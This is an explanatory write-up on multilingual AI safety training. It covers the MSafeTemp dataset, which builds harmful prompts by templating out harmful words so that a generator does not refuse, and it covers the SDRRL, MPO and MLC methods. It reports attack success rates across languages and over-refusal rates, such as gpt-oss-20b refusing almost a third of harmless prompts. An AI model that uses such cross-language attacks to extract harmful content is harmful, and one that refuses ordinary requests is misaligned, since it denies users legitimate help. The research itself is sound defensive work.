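The later and much larger attempt is MSafeTemp, a dataset that a team at ETH Zurich presented in *How I Aligned Your Model* in October 2026. The team names four obstacles to collecting safety data beyond English:

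- Recruiting native speakers for such sensitive work is slow and expensive.
- Human red-teaming gives the best prompts but rarely covers low-resource languages at scale.
- Machine translation carries over the English setting and adds nothing specific to the new one.
- Language models often refuse to write or translate harmful prompts, because their own safety training works.

The third obstacle also explains why translated benchmarks miss culturally specific harms. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a test in which OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, writing in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. They also report that training on naively translated data made LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore, perform worse.

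### Prompts from templates

The MSafeTemp pipeline avoids the fourth obstacle by removing the harmful words from a prompt before translating it. Google's Gemma 4 finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces each with a slot named after its type, such as a substance or a target group. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, checks that the template is complete and faithful to the original. Gemma then translates the text around the slots. If the judge model finds a fault in the translation, Gemma rewrites only the faulty passages, up to three times. Gemma also writes two paraphrases, so each request has three templates in every language.

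The same steps applied to a harmless request, with Swahili as the target language, would look like this:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| English request | Write a message inviting students to a music festival. |
| English template | Write a message inviting ⟨group⟩ to ⟨event⟩. |
| Swahili template | Andika ujumbe wa kuwaalika ⟨group⟩ kwenye ⟨event⟩. |
| Generic terms | Andika ujumbe wa kuwaalika wazazi kwenye mkutano wa shule. (parents; a school meeting) |
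| Local terms | Andika ujumbe wa kuwaalika wakulima kwenye maonyesho ya Nane Nane. (farmers; Tanzania's August agricultural fair) |

Gemma writes out each full sentence around the terms it has chosen, because a program that pasted words into the slots could make grammatical errors. In Swahili, for example, "to invite" is "kuwaalika" for several parents but "kumwalika" for one teacher, and many other languages have similar rules.

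The real pipeline fills each template in three ways. The first uses harmful terms to restore the original intent, with five fills per template, giving up to 15 prompts per request in each language. The second uses harmless terms, so the prompt is worded like a dangerous one but asks for something innocent. The third uses local terms from a "cultural card", a list of a few dozen groups, organisations, events and charged concepts that Gemma drew up for each language and another Google model checked.

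The judge then gives a separate yes or no on whether each harmful prompt is really harmful, well written, coherent and faithful to the original, and ordinary code combines the answers. In an earlier version, the judge sometimes reasoned that a prompt was harmful but then returned the opposite verdict.

Harmful terms were easy to produce. The pipeline reached 94% of the intended number for the training data, and the judge rejected only about 1%. Harmless terms were harder because swapping a few nouns often leaves a request dangerous, and the judge accepted about half of them. Local terms fitted only 28% of the templates, since a term has to match the slot's type, make historical sense in the sentence and not turn a victim into a perpetrator.

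The accepted harmless prompts are either "direct", meaning they are safe to answer in full, or "bounded", meaning they have a legitimate use but a complete answer would reveal something dangerous. The team measures over-refusal only on direct prompts, where a refusal is clearly a mistake, and uses bounded prompts to train models to help while leaving out the dangerous detail.

### How large the dataset is, and how good

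MSafeTemp has 1,841,915 prompts in its 44 training languages, with 1,473,095 for training and 368,820 for testing. The paper gives this size both as 1.8 million and, less precisely, as more than 1 million. A separate test set has 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, 16 of which are absent from the training data.

The prompts are less varied than these totals suggest. All 1.8 million derive from 2,500 English requests, about 740 prompts per request, in WildGuardMix, an existing safety dataset. The 60-language set comes from 200 HarmBench requests. No prompt derived from a test request is used in training.

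Human checks were few, with 15 sets of ratings covering English, Chinese and nine European languages or dialects. The raters were safety specialists who were native or fluent speakers. On average they scored the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit, though Greek scored only 3.38 and 3.23. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones, often because a softened or fictional version still seemed harmful to them. Some of what the test counts as over-refusal may therefore be reasonable caution.

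No human rated prompts in any African or South Asian language, so the judge model's assessments are the only evidence of the quality of the Yoruba, Amharic and Bengali prompts.

### Open models on the translated prompts

The team tested several open models on the HarmBench part of the dataset. The first two columns of figures show English attack success rates, first for the original requests and then for prompts made with the same templates.

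| Model | English, original | English, templated | Translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 5.3% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 6.0% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 31.8% |

Olmo's rate ranged from 2.4% in French and 2.5% in Spanish to about 25% in Bengali, Albanian and Greek. Llama's rate fell from 13.0% on the original prompts to 8.0% on the templated English prompts, so part of its overall fall to 5.3% is unrelated to language. The 13.0% is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5% to 18.0%, because there are only 200 original prompts.

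gpt-oss-20b had a very low attack success rate but refused almost a third of harmless prompts. Qwen 3.5 was about as safe and refused 3.5%, although on the harmless versions of the WildGuardMix prompts, most of which began as jailbreaks, it refused 17%. The comparison may also favour gpt-oss-20b a little, since the judge comes from the same family of models.

Local terms did not make prompts more dangerous overall. They lowered the attack success rate for five of seven leading models, including Apertus 70B (from 13.0% to 6.0%), and raised it for Apertus 8B. But the localized prompts were also worded more freely, so the team ran a controlled version in twelve languages that changed only the terms. In that version, attacks with generic and local terms succeeded about equally often, but on partly different requests. Of the attacks that succeeded with only one kind of term, about 45% did so with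 local terms.

In one German example, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 refused all five generic versions of a request to organise harassment, including one about football fans targeting a referee, but complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used that movement's insult for naturalised citizens. A translated test set would have recorded Olmo as safe on that request.

### What the training achieved

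For SFT, the team mixed about 208,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals, 201,000 harmless prompts with helpful answers, and 1.85 million general instructions. They trained Apertus on the whole mix, and Llama and Olmo on a sample of 400,000 examples.

Each model was then trained with DPO on pairs of its own answers. After SFT the models rarely complied with harmful requests, so few pairs could contrast a refusal with an unsafe answer. In 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs for Apertus, the preferred answer was instead a helpful one and the rejected answer was a needless refusal. In RefusEU, by contrast, the preferred answer was always a refusal.

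| Model and stage | ASR, multilingual | Over-refusal, English | Over-refusal, multilingual | School maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B, as released | 10.3% | 20.8% | 10.3% | 63.3% |
| + SFT | 3.0% | 10.2% | 13.4% | 50.3% |
| + SFT + DPO | 1.4% | 6.2% | 6.3% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 15.9% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 84.0% |
| + SFT | 1.7% | 6.4% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
| + SFT + DPO | 2.0% | 5.8% | 5.3% | 68.5% |
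| Olmo 3 7B, as released | 21.5% | 10.3% | 2.7% | 83.0% |
| + SFT | 4.3% | 10.3% | 28.4% | 75.6% |
| + SFT + DPO | 2.9% | 10.1% | 19.8% | 76.2% |

The attack success rates and over-refusal rates are for HarmBench prompts.

SFT produced nearly all of the safety improvement, but it also made all three models refuse more harmless prompts in languages other than English. DPO then removed most of that increase for Llama and brought Apertus below its level before SFT. Olmo kept a large part of the increase, with over-refusal rising from 2.7% to 19.8% in other languages while staying at about 10% in English. Most of the extra refusals after SFT were partial or hedged answers, according to a second judge model that counted only full refusals.

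On OR-Bench, the English over-refusal test, Apertus's refusal rate fell from 82.6% to 34.6%, while Llama's rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. The team's judge classified about a fifth of OR-Bench's supposedly harmless prompts as harmful, so even a perfect model would refuse some of them. The loss in mathematics is harder to excuse. The team suspects that the quality of its general instruction data caused it, and if so, a better mix would avoid much of the loss.

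The measured gain in safety could partly reflect the judge's particular criteria, because gpt-oss-120b approved the training answers and a closely related model graded the test. On a sample of 5,000 responses, two judges from Meta's Llama family agreed only moderately with the original judge about which answers were unsafe (kappas of 0.40 and 0.46). By their labels, the attack success rate still fell by between 6.5 and 17 points from the released models to the fully trained ones, compared with between 8.4 and 13.7 points by the original judge's labels.

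### Was pretraining the obstacle?

The ETH Zurich team added no pretraining, so its results bear on the argument of Shen and colleagues. If fine-tuning cannot make a model safe in a language it has seldom read, the attack success rate in Yoruba should hardly have moved. These are the rates for the released models and for the same models after SFT and DPO:

| Language | In the training data? | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
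|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Urdu | No | 7.6% → 1.3% | 22.8% → 1.5% | 25.8% → 5.2% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

Urdu and Hausa were among the low-resource languages in the 2024 experiment, and here responses in both became safer without any training examples in either language. Across all 16 unseen languages, Llama's average fell from 16.0% to 2.1%, compared with 2.0% in the languages it was trained on. The average for unseen languages somewhat overstates how well the method generalizes, because several of them are closely related to a training language, such as Bosnian to Croatian or Galician to Portuguese.

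The team ran MultiJail on a public Llama model trained on RefusEU, which contains only European languages. The model's attack success rate in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese rounded to zero, compared with 4.3% for Meta's version, but the test did not measure how many harmless requests the model would refuse. A Llama trained with MPO, a pairwise alignment method, had a rate of 5.1%, so it was no safer than Meta's. The weight-editing methods that Lemofouet and colleagues review improve safety in low-resource languages without new pretraining.

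The claim that fine-tuning can do little for low-resource languages therefore does not hold for these newer models. But its success may still depend on pretraining data. Apertus and Llama 3.1 were probably pretrained on far more Urdu and Hausa than Llama 2 was, which may be why fine-tuning now works. The 60 languages do not include Kamba, Igbo or Mongolian, the other three low-resource languages in the 2024 experiment.

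The attack success rate against Olmo in Amharic quadrupled, to 23.1%, even though the training data included Amharic. This may be because the released model could hardly write Amharic, and training on harmless prompts taught it to answer in the language before it had learned to recognise dangerous requests there. The team does not test this explanation.

### What a new language still requires

The pipeline makes large amounts of data easy to produce, because adding a language takes computing time rather than weeks of people writing or translating disturbing text. The harmless counterparts are arguably more useful than the harmful prompts, because they let the team measure over-refusal in 60 languages and then train the model to reduce it.

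But the generator has to write the language well, and the judge has to read it well enough to notice the generator's mistakes. Both are doubtful for the languages that most need data. The generator and the judge come from different companies, which reduces the risk that they share the same weaknesses, but both may have been trained on very little Yoruba. The pipeline already seems to have had some trouble in these languages. For the training set, it filled about 12,000 slots with harmless terms in English, 5,500 in Yoruba and 5,000 in Amharic. Fewer harmless examples mean less protection against over-refusal in Yoruba and Amharic.

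Grammatical quality depends on the generator alone, because the team tried a separate automatic grammar check and dropped it after an audit in German. Most of the errors it flagged were not real, and some of its corrections introduced new errors. If such a check fails in German, it is unlikely to be reliable in Zulu. The team reviewed cultural cards by hand only for a few languages that its members know, and Zulu has no card.

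Local terms also cover only part of what makes a harm culturally specific. Every prompt has the structure of an English request, with a local name or insult inserted. The toxic products that gpt-oss-20b recommended in Hausa are a different kind of failure, because a person might well have asked about them in good faith. Finding such failures requires knowing which products people in northern Nigeria buy.

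## Pairwise alignment with English: SDRRL and MPO

Pairwise alignment uses a model's own English behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, as the reference for training it in other languages, such as Swahili. For each target language, trainers take an English prompt and its translation, and train the model until its behaviour on the translation matches its behaviour on the original. Bu and colleagues treat SDRRL and MPO as representative of this approach. SDRRL copies the text of the model's English answers, while MPO copies how strongly the model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in English.

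### SDRRL: copying English answers

Self-distillation trains a model on its own outputs, whereas ordinary distillation trains it to imitate another model's. In *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used self-distillation to improve a model's general ability in languages other than English. They ran no safety tests, but later safety papers adopted the method.

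They started with 52,002 English instructions that came with reference answers, and had the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 write its own answer to each. They sampled equally from the reference answers and the model's answers, then translated questions and answers into the target language with NLLB. A quality-estimation model rejected poor translations. Each item could then appear in four combinations:

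| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| English | English |
| Target language | English |
| English | Target language |
| Target language | Target language |

The two mixed combinations are meant to bring the model's representations of the two languages closer together and stop it from answering in the wrong language. For the same reason, a program replaced words in the questions with their dictionary translations, each with a probability of 15%, and left the answers unchanged.

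Machine translation can teach a model bad habits, so the training data also included 1,000 existing sentence pairs per language. These became translation exercises and sentences to complete. The loss is the SFT loss, averaged within each of the six sets of data and then added up:

L_SDRRL = Σ over six sets [ average of −log P(y | x) in that set ]

Because of the averaging, the small set of translation exercises counts as much as any of the four much larger sets.

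Zhang and colleagues tested SDRRL on 14 target languages, training on one at a time. On BELEBELE, a reading test with four possible answers per question, the SDRRL models averaged 50.6% in their target languages, compared with 45.6% for fine-tuning on English alone and 48.3% for fine-tuning on translated reference answers. In English, SDRRL scored 66.3%, English-only fine-tuning 65.4% and translated reference answers 64.6%.

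Most of the advantage over plain translation came from the model's own answers. When Zhang and colleagues used only the reference answers and kept everything else the same, the average fell to 48.6%. Dropping the code-switched words or the translation exercises lowered the average on this test by only about 0.2 points, though it hurt the model's writing more.

In a test on Indonesian, Japanese and Korean, SDRRL improved comprehension by 6.3 points with English as the anchor but by only 2.9 with French. Llama 2 is weaker in French than in English, and NLLB also translates less well from French, so the gap could come from a weaker teacher, worse translations or both.

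Little of the evidence comes from low-resource languages. Most of the 14 languages, such as Czech and Japanese, have plenty of text. Zhang and colleagues also trained SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Khmer, and its Khmer score rose from 32.6% to 33.7%, compared with 25% for guessing.

One result bears directly on safety. Llama 2 often answered in English when asked a question in another language, and SDRRL reduced this. By contrast, English-only safety training made the smaller RefusEU model switch to English more often. Training on refusals in the target language should avoid this.

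### The reward gap

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimisation, does not try to reproduce any particular English text. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, begin with a measure of how strongly a model favours a safe response y⁺ over an unsafe response y⁻ to the same prompt:

RG = (1/|y⁺|) log P(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log P(y⁻ | x)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, so each term is an average log-probability per token. The formula comes from SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model.

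Dividing by length matters because refusals are usually short and harmful answers long. Suppose a refusal has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, and a harmful answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. Their total log-probabilities are −6.9 and −22.3, so the refusal seems far more likely, but only because it has fewer tokens. Per token, the log-probabilities are −0.69 and −0.22. The reward gap is then −0.47, which correctly reflects the higher probability the model gives each token of the harmful answer.

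Zhao and colleagues measured the gap on 100 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, translated with Google Translate, and compared it with the attack success rate on the same prompts:

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: gap | ASR | Gemma 2 9B: gap | ASR | Qwen 2.5 7B: gap | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.58 | 9% | 2.32 | 0% | 1.87 | 13% |
| Chinese | 0.36 | 22% | 0.69 | 9% | 1.81 | 9% |
| Arabic | 0.60 | 15% | 0.76 | 4% | 0.78 | 20% |
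| Korean | 0.29 | 50% | 0.44 | 14% | 0.69 | 21% |
| Bengali | 0.04 | 55% | 0.42 | 24% | 0.14 | 69% |
| Swahili | 0.05 | 57% | 0.41 | 26% | 0.20 | 98% |

A gap of 1.58 means that a typical token of the safe response is about 4.9 times as likely as a typical token of the unsafe one. In Bengali, Llama's gap is only 0.04, a ratio of 1.04, so typical tokens of the two responses are almost equally likely.

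Within each model, languages with a larger gap generally have a lower attack success rate, but the relationship is loose. Gemma's gaps in Korean and Bengali are almost equal, yet its attack success rate is 10 points higher in Bengali. Qwen has a slightly larger gap in Swahili than in Bengali, and its attack success rate is much higher in Swahili.

DPO's reward does not follow the same pattern. Zhao and colleagues calculated it using each model's pretrained version as the reference, because developers do not release the intermediate model that DPO normally uses. By that measure, Llama's preference for safe responses was stronger in Bengali (32.2) than in English (27.0), even though the model is far less safe in Bengali.

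### The MPO loss

MPO trains the model to have the same reward gap in the target language as in English. The first part of its loss is

L₁ = (β × RG_target − RG_English)²

The target-language gap comes from the model in training, while the English gap comes from a frozen copy of the original model and so is fixed for each prompt. Zhao and colleagues set the constant β to 1 for Llama and 1.5 for the other two models.

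Llama's average gap is 0.04 in Bengali and 1.58 in English, so with β at 1 the loss starts at (0.04 − 1.58)², or 2.37. It falls to 0.34 if training raises the Bengali gap to 1.00, reaches zero at 1.58, and rises again to 0.18 at 2.00. Minimizing the loss therefore shrinks a gap that is already larger than the English one, although Zhao and colleagues write that such a gap would be preserved or even enlarged.

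The main difference from DPO is that MPO uses the English gap as a limit on how far the model separates the two responses. DPO's loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the other, even if a bad translation has turned both into near-nonsense. The size of each MPO update is also proportional to the remaining distance from the English gap, so at the start Bengali, which is 1.54 short, gets larger updates than Arabic, which is 0.98 short.

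With β at 1.5, a smaller gap satisfies the loss. Gemma's English gap is 2.32, so its target gap in the other languages is about 1.55.

The second part of the loss is meant to protect English:

L₂ = ‖h_English − h_English,ref‖²

Here h is the model's representation of the English prompt at its last token, and h_ref is the same representation in the frozen copy. The term grows as training moves the representation away from its original position. The full loss is L₁ + L₂.

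The English gap must be calculated from the frozen copy because the model could otherwise reduce L₁ by becoming less safe in English. When Zhao and colleagues calculated the gap from the model being trained, Llama's attack success rate on English MultiJail prompts rose from 14.60% to 56.51%. Gemma was hardly affected, and the paper does not explain why.

### What 700 pairs achieved

The training set was small, with 700 preference pairs, 100 in each of seven languages. The English pairs used harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the model's own refusal as the safe response and a response from the dataset as the unsafe one. Google Translate produced the Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili versions of the prompts and both responses.

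Zhao and colleagues trained the three models on these pairs with MPO and with nine other methods, including SFT and DPO, and tuned the settings of each. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail:

| Method | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Bengali | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.60% | 20.32% | 16.83% | 52.38% | 49.52% | 37.78% | 31.91% |
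| SFT | 12.70% | 9.84% | 8.57% | 31.43% | 31.75% | 39.37% | 22.28% |
| DPO | 6.35% | 3.17% | 2.54% | 15.87% | 22.86% | 37.14% | 14.65% |
| SDRRL | 4.76% | 4.13% | 3.81% | 18.41% | 21.90% | 21.59% | 12.43% |
| ORPO | 9.52% | 2.86% | 1.27% | 15.24% | 18.73% | 21.27% | 11.48% |
| MPO | 2.22% | 0.95% | 1.90% | 4.76% | 12.38% | 10.79% | 5.98% |

ORPO, another preference method without a reference model, came second. DPO barely changed the Swahili rate on this test, although its training data included 100 Swahili pairs. MPO used the same pairs and cut the rate by more than two-thirds.

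Two other tests gave similar results for Llama. On AdvBench-X, a translated set of harmful instructions, MPO reduced the average rate from 20.86% to 2.27%. On CSRT, whose prompts each mix up to ten languages, it reduced the rate from 18.10% to 1.59%.

The other models improved less. Gemma's MultiJail average fell from 10.95% to 6.77%, and Qwen's from 37.62% to 30.32%. MPO also made Aya-101, a 13-billion-parameter multilingual model, safer on AdvBench-X. Zhao and colleagues did not test models as large as 32 billion parameters. Later reproductions of both SDRRL and MPO gave conflicting results.

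GPT-4o judged the answers and counted anything other than a meaningful refusal, including irrelevant text, as a successful attack. Some of the improvement in Bengali and Swahili may therefore come from replacing incoherent answers with refusals. That is still an improvement for users, but the original model did not necessarily give usable help with a crime half of the time in Bengali.

The fall in Llama's English attack success rate to one-seventh of its original level is also surprising. L₁ trains the model to match the original English gap in the other languages, and L₂ penalises changes to the English representations, so neither term targets such a reduction. The training probably made the model more likely to refuse in general, beyond any transfer of its existing English behaviour.

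A model that refuses more readily might also refuse more harmless requests, and Zhao and colleagues did not test for this. Every training prompt was harmful, and the preferred response was a refusal. They did test general ability, but those tests are unlikely to detect over-refusal. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4o scores from 1 to 10, Llama's score went from 7.31 to 7.25 in English and from 4.81 to 4.92 on average in the other languages. Its scores on school mathematics rose, and those on multilingual MMLU fell slightly.

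Removing L₂, the term that protects English, lowered MT-Bench scores more in the other languages than in English. Scores fell from 5.26 to 4.41 in Japanese and from 4.11 to 3.46 in Bengali, but only from 7.25 to 7.19 in English. The average attack success rate was slightly lower without L₂, at 4.87%.

Two other changes made Llama less safe than it was before any training. Without length normalisation, the average attack success rate was 45.13%. Replacing L₂ with a more common penalty, which keeps the model's output probabilities close to their original values, gave a rate of 42.06%.

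### How much depends on English

Zhao and colleagues repeated the Llama training with other anchor languages to test whether English was essential. They also tried giving every prompt the same fixed target gap. The table sorts these runs by gap size, using the averages measured earlier for the four anchor languages.

| Gap to match | Average size | Average MultiJail ASR | Average MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
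| Bengali gap | 0.04 | 58.20% | not reported |
| Swahili gap | 0.05 | 44.50% | not reported |
| Constant | 0.1 | 56.91% | 4.82 |
| Constant | 0.5 | 21.17% | 5.09 |
| Arabic gap | 0.60 | 16.99% | not reported |
| Constant | 1.0 | 7.20% | 4.99 |
| Constant | 1.58 | 5.13% | 5.17 |
| English gap (MPO) | 1.58 | 5.98% | 5.25 |
| Constant | 2.0 | 2.12% | 4.47 |

Training with a poor anchor language is worse than not training. With Bengali as the anchor, the average rate rose from 31.91% to 58.20%, and the English rate rose from 14.60% to 35.56%. The model hardly distinguished between safe and unsafe responses in Bengali, and the loss in effect trained it to stop distinguishing between them in every language.

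The runs with constants give little support to Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the separate English gap for each prompt is a better guide than a single average. A constant of 1.58, the average English gap, produced a slightly lower average attack success rate than MPO and a slightly lower MT-Bench score. Its attack success rate was lower than MPO's in Bengali (6.35% against 12.38%) and higher in Swahili (13.97% against 10.79%). The two average attack success rates differ by about 16 of 1,890 prompts, too few to favour either method.

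The size of the gap, whatever its source, seems to explain most of the results in the table. The Arabic anchor did about as well as one would expect from a constant of 0.6, and the Bengali anchor did about as badly as a constant of 0.1. If gap size is the main factor, MPO transfers less from English than its description suggests. The training pairs already label which response is safe, and English contributes a sensible value for how strongly the model should prefer it.

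The English gap is still useful because it supplies a value that works, while a developer without an anchor would have to find the right constant by trial and error. A constant of 2.0 cut the attack success rate to 2.12% but lowered the MT-Bench average from the original model's 5.17 to 4.47, and larger constants also damaged the model.

Qwen is an exception. Its gaps in English and Chinese are almost the same, but the average attack success rate was lower with Chinese as the anchor (30.32%) than with English (35.61%). The size of the gap is therefore not the only thing that affects how well an anchor works. Zhao and colleagues used Chinese for their main Qwen results.

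Zhang and colleagues warn that a model aligned to English with SDRRL might follow the cultural practices of English speakers when it answers in African languages. Zhao and colleagues' argument implies that this matters less for safety, because developers such as OpenAI and Meta apply the same usage rules everywhere. That is reasonable for a request for bomb-making instructions, but not for harms specific to a place, because a model that has not learned about them in English has no safe behaviour to transfer.

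### Why each language still needs responses

MPO requires pairs of good and bad responses in each target language, because the formula for the reward gap uses both, although Lemofouet and colleagues write that it does not. To calculate the Bengali gap, the trainer needs a safe and an unsafe Bengali response to the same prompt, and Zhao and colleagues translated both. SDRRL needs only good answers, but they must also be in the target language, because SFT trains the model to imitate them.

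Both methods therefore rely on target-language supervision. Trainers don't have to write new responses for each added language, but they do have to translate existing ones and do more training. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a method that needs no response data.

MPO can work even with poor translations. In one experiment, Llama translated the preference data itself instead of relying on Google Translate. After training on this data with a version of DPO, the model gave unsafe responses to 80.00% of Bengali prompts and 81.27% of Swahili ones. With MPO, the rates were 8.89% and 11.12%. MPO also beat the other methods with all three sizes of NLLB as the translator. Increasing the data from 100 to 400 pairs per language changed the results only slightly.

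The requirement is therefore fairly easy to meet for a language that a translation system covers. Producing a hundred prompts with two responses each is much less work than producing the 2,889 pairs per language in RefusEU. The requirement is still hard to meet for languages in which no available system can produce a recognisable refusal. MPO's tests include no such language, since Google Translate and GPT-4o handle both of its low-resource languages, Bengali and Swahili.

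### Why the results stay uneven

After MPO, Llama failed on 39 of the 315 prompts in Bengali and 34 in Swahili, but on only 7 in English and 3 in Chinese. The gap between the best and worst languages shrank from 38 percentage points to 11, but the worst language now had 13 times as many failures as the best, up from 3.6 times.

Bu and colleagues argue that if the alignment works, the target languages should all end up about equally safe, because they have the same anchor. They attribute the differences in safety to methods that align each language independently and so fail to make full use of what the model has learned in English.

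The loss allows such differences. MPO trains on all its languages in one run, but L₁ compares each of them only with English. No term compares Bengali with Chinese, and a large improvement in Chinese can make up for a small one in Bengali. The original tests of SDRRL used only one target language per run.

Yet a shared anchor would not guarantee equal safety, even if every language matched it perfectly in training. The model has to generalize from 100 training prompts to new ones, which is harder in a language it handles poorly. Training might reproduce Qwen's English gap exactly on the Swahili training prompts and still have little effect on how the model answers a Swahili request on another subject.

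The reward gap also compares only two possible responses. It can strongly favor the safe Swahili response over the unsafe one while the model produces neither, because a third, meaningless text is more likely than both. This probably explains much of why MPO reduced Qwen's attack success rate in Swahili only from 98.10% to 92.38%. Before MPO, Qwen scored 2.37 out of 10 on MT-Bench in Swahili. Zhao and colleagues report that its answers in Bengali and Swahili often had nothing to do with the prompt.

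## MLC: one consistency loss over all languages

SDRRL and MPO compare each target language with English separately, and both leave some languages well behind others. Bu and colleagues proposed multilingual consistency (MLC), which compares all the languages at once. MLC keeps ordinary safety training in English and adds a loss that falls as the model's representations of a prompt and its translations become more similar. It needs prompts in every language, but responses only in English.

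The method assumes that a model will respond similarly to prompts it represents similarly. Developers care about agreement between the responses, but Bu and colleagues consider that hard to optimise directly, so their loss acts on the representations.

### From ten prompts to one matrix

Bu and colleagues trained on ten languages, five of which they class as high-resource (English, Chinese, Russian, Japanese and Arabic) and five as low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish). For each training prompt, the method works as follows:

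1. GPT-4o translates the English prompt into the other nine languages before training starts.
2. The model reads all ten versions. The trainer takes the vector h at the last token of each, by default from the final layer.
3. A linear projection turns each h into a new vector r = Wh + b. The numbers in W and b change during training, along with the model's own weights.
4. Dividing each r by its length gives a vector z of length 1, so that only its direction matters.
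5. The ten vectors z become the columns of a matrix Z, and the loss depends on the singular values of Z.

### Singular values

The singular values of a matrix describe how its columns spread over different directions. The ten vectors can be pictured as arrows of length 1 that start from the same point. Each arrow casts a shadow on any line through that point, and the closer the arrow lies to the line, the longer the shadow. Some line gives the largest sum of the ten squared shadow lengths, and the first singular value, σ₁, is the square root of that sum. The second, σ₂, comes in the same way from the best line at right angles to the first, and each later value from the best line at right angles to all the earlier ones.

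Every arrow has length 1, so the squares of the singular values add up to the number of arrows. If ten arrows lie on one line, σ₁ is √10, about 3.16, and the other nine values are zero. If they are at right angles to one another, all ten values are 1.

Suppose there are only two languages, English and Swahili, and their vectors are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5. The best line runs midway between them, 30 degrees from each. Each vector's projection onto this line has length 0.87, and the squares of the two lengths add up to 1.5, so σ₁ is √1.5, or about 1.22. On the perpendicular line, each projection has length 0.5, so σ₂ is √0.5, or about 0.71. For any two languages whose cosine similarity c is zero or more, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c).

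Bu and colleagues want all ten vectors to lie on one line, which is equivalent to Z having rank 1. The Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem gives the squared distance from Z to the nearest rank-1 matrix as the sum of the squares of all the singular values except the first. The squares of all the singular values add up to m, the number of languages, so this squared distance is m − σ₁². Raising σ₁ therefore brings the vectors closer to a shared line, which doesn't have to be known in advance.

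### The loss

To turn this into a training loss, Bu and colleagues apply a softmax, which converts a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, and train the model to give σ₁ nearly all of the total:

L_cons = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σ_j exp(σ_j/τ) ]

The sum runs over all the singular values, and the trainer averages the loss over the prompts in a batch. The paper justifies the softmax by arguing that σ₁ alone could grow without limit and that maximising it would not suppress competing directions. Neither argument holds for vectors of length 1, because σ₁ then cannot exceed √m and can grow only at the expense of the other singular values. The softmax does, however, make the strength of the constraint adjustable through the constant τ, called the temperature.

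These are the values for two languages with τ at 0.2, the setting that Bu and colleagues recommend:

| Cosine between the two vectors | σ₁ | σ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right angles) | 1 | 1 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.072 |
| 0.9 | 1.38 | 0.32 | 0.005 |
| 1 (same direction) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.001 |
| −1 (opposite directions) | 1.41 | 0 | 0.001 |

Most of the loss disappears by the time the cosine reaches 0.5. At a cosine of 0.9, the loss falls only about a fiftieth as fast as it does at zero. A loss of 1 − c, the usual way to bring two vectors together, falls at the same rate throughout. A higher temperature τ makes the MLC loss stricter. At a cosine of 0.5, the loss is 0.006 when τ is 0.1 and 0.30 when τ is 0.5.

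The last row of the table shows that two vectors pointing in opposite directions count as perfectly aligned, because squaring a shadow removes its sign. A model might still treat the two prompts in opposite ways. This does not seem to have happened in practice. Bu and colleagues averaged the similarities between all ten languages over 20 test prompts and found uniformly high values after MLC. In the original model, only a few pairs of languages were very similar, and English-only DPO did not make the similarities uniform.

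That result is better than the formula alone would suggest. Suppose nine languages agree perfectly and the tenth is at right angles to them. The singular values are then 3, 1 and eight zeros, and with τ at 0.2 the loss is about 0.00005. The average of 1 − c over all 45 pairs of languages would be 0.2. In theory, then, MLC barely penalizes a single language that has fallen behind. The paper does not discuss this case, so it is unclear why the low-resource languages caught up so thoroughly.

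### Why only English responses are necessary

The full training loss is

L_total = L_align + λ L_cons

where L_align is an ordinary safety loss, such as SFT or DPO, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term. L_align uses the English prompt with its English responses. L_cons uses the prompt in ten languages and no responses at all. A Swahili response appears nowhere in the formula, so nobody has to write, translate or check one, whereas MPO needs two for every prompt.

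The English examples teach the model to prefer the safe response, and the consistency term is supposed to carry this preference to the other languages. The model computes the first token of its answer from the final-layer vector at the end of the prompt. If the vector for a Swahili prompt points in nearly the same direction as the one for its English original, the model will probably begin both answers the same way.

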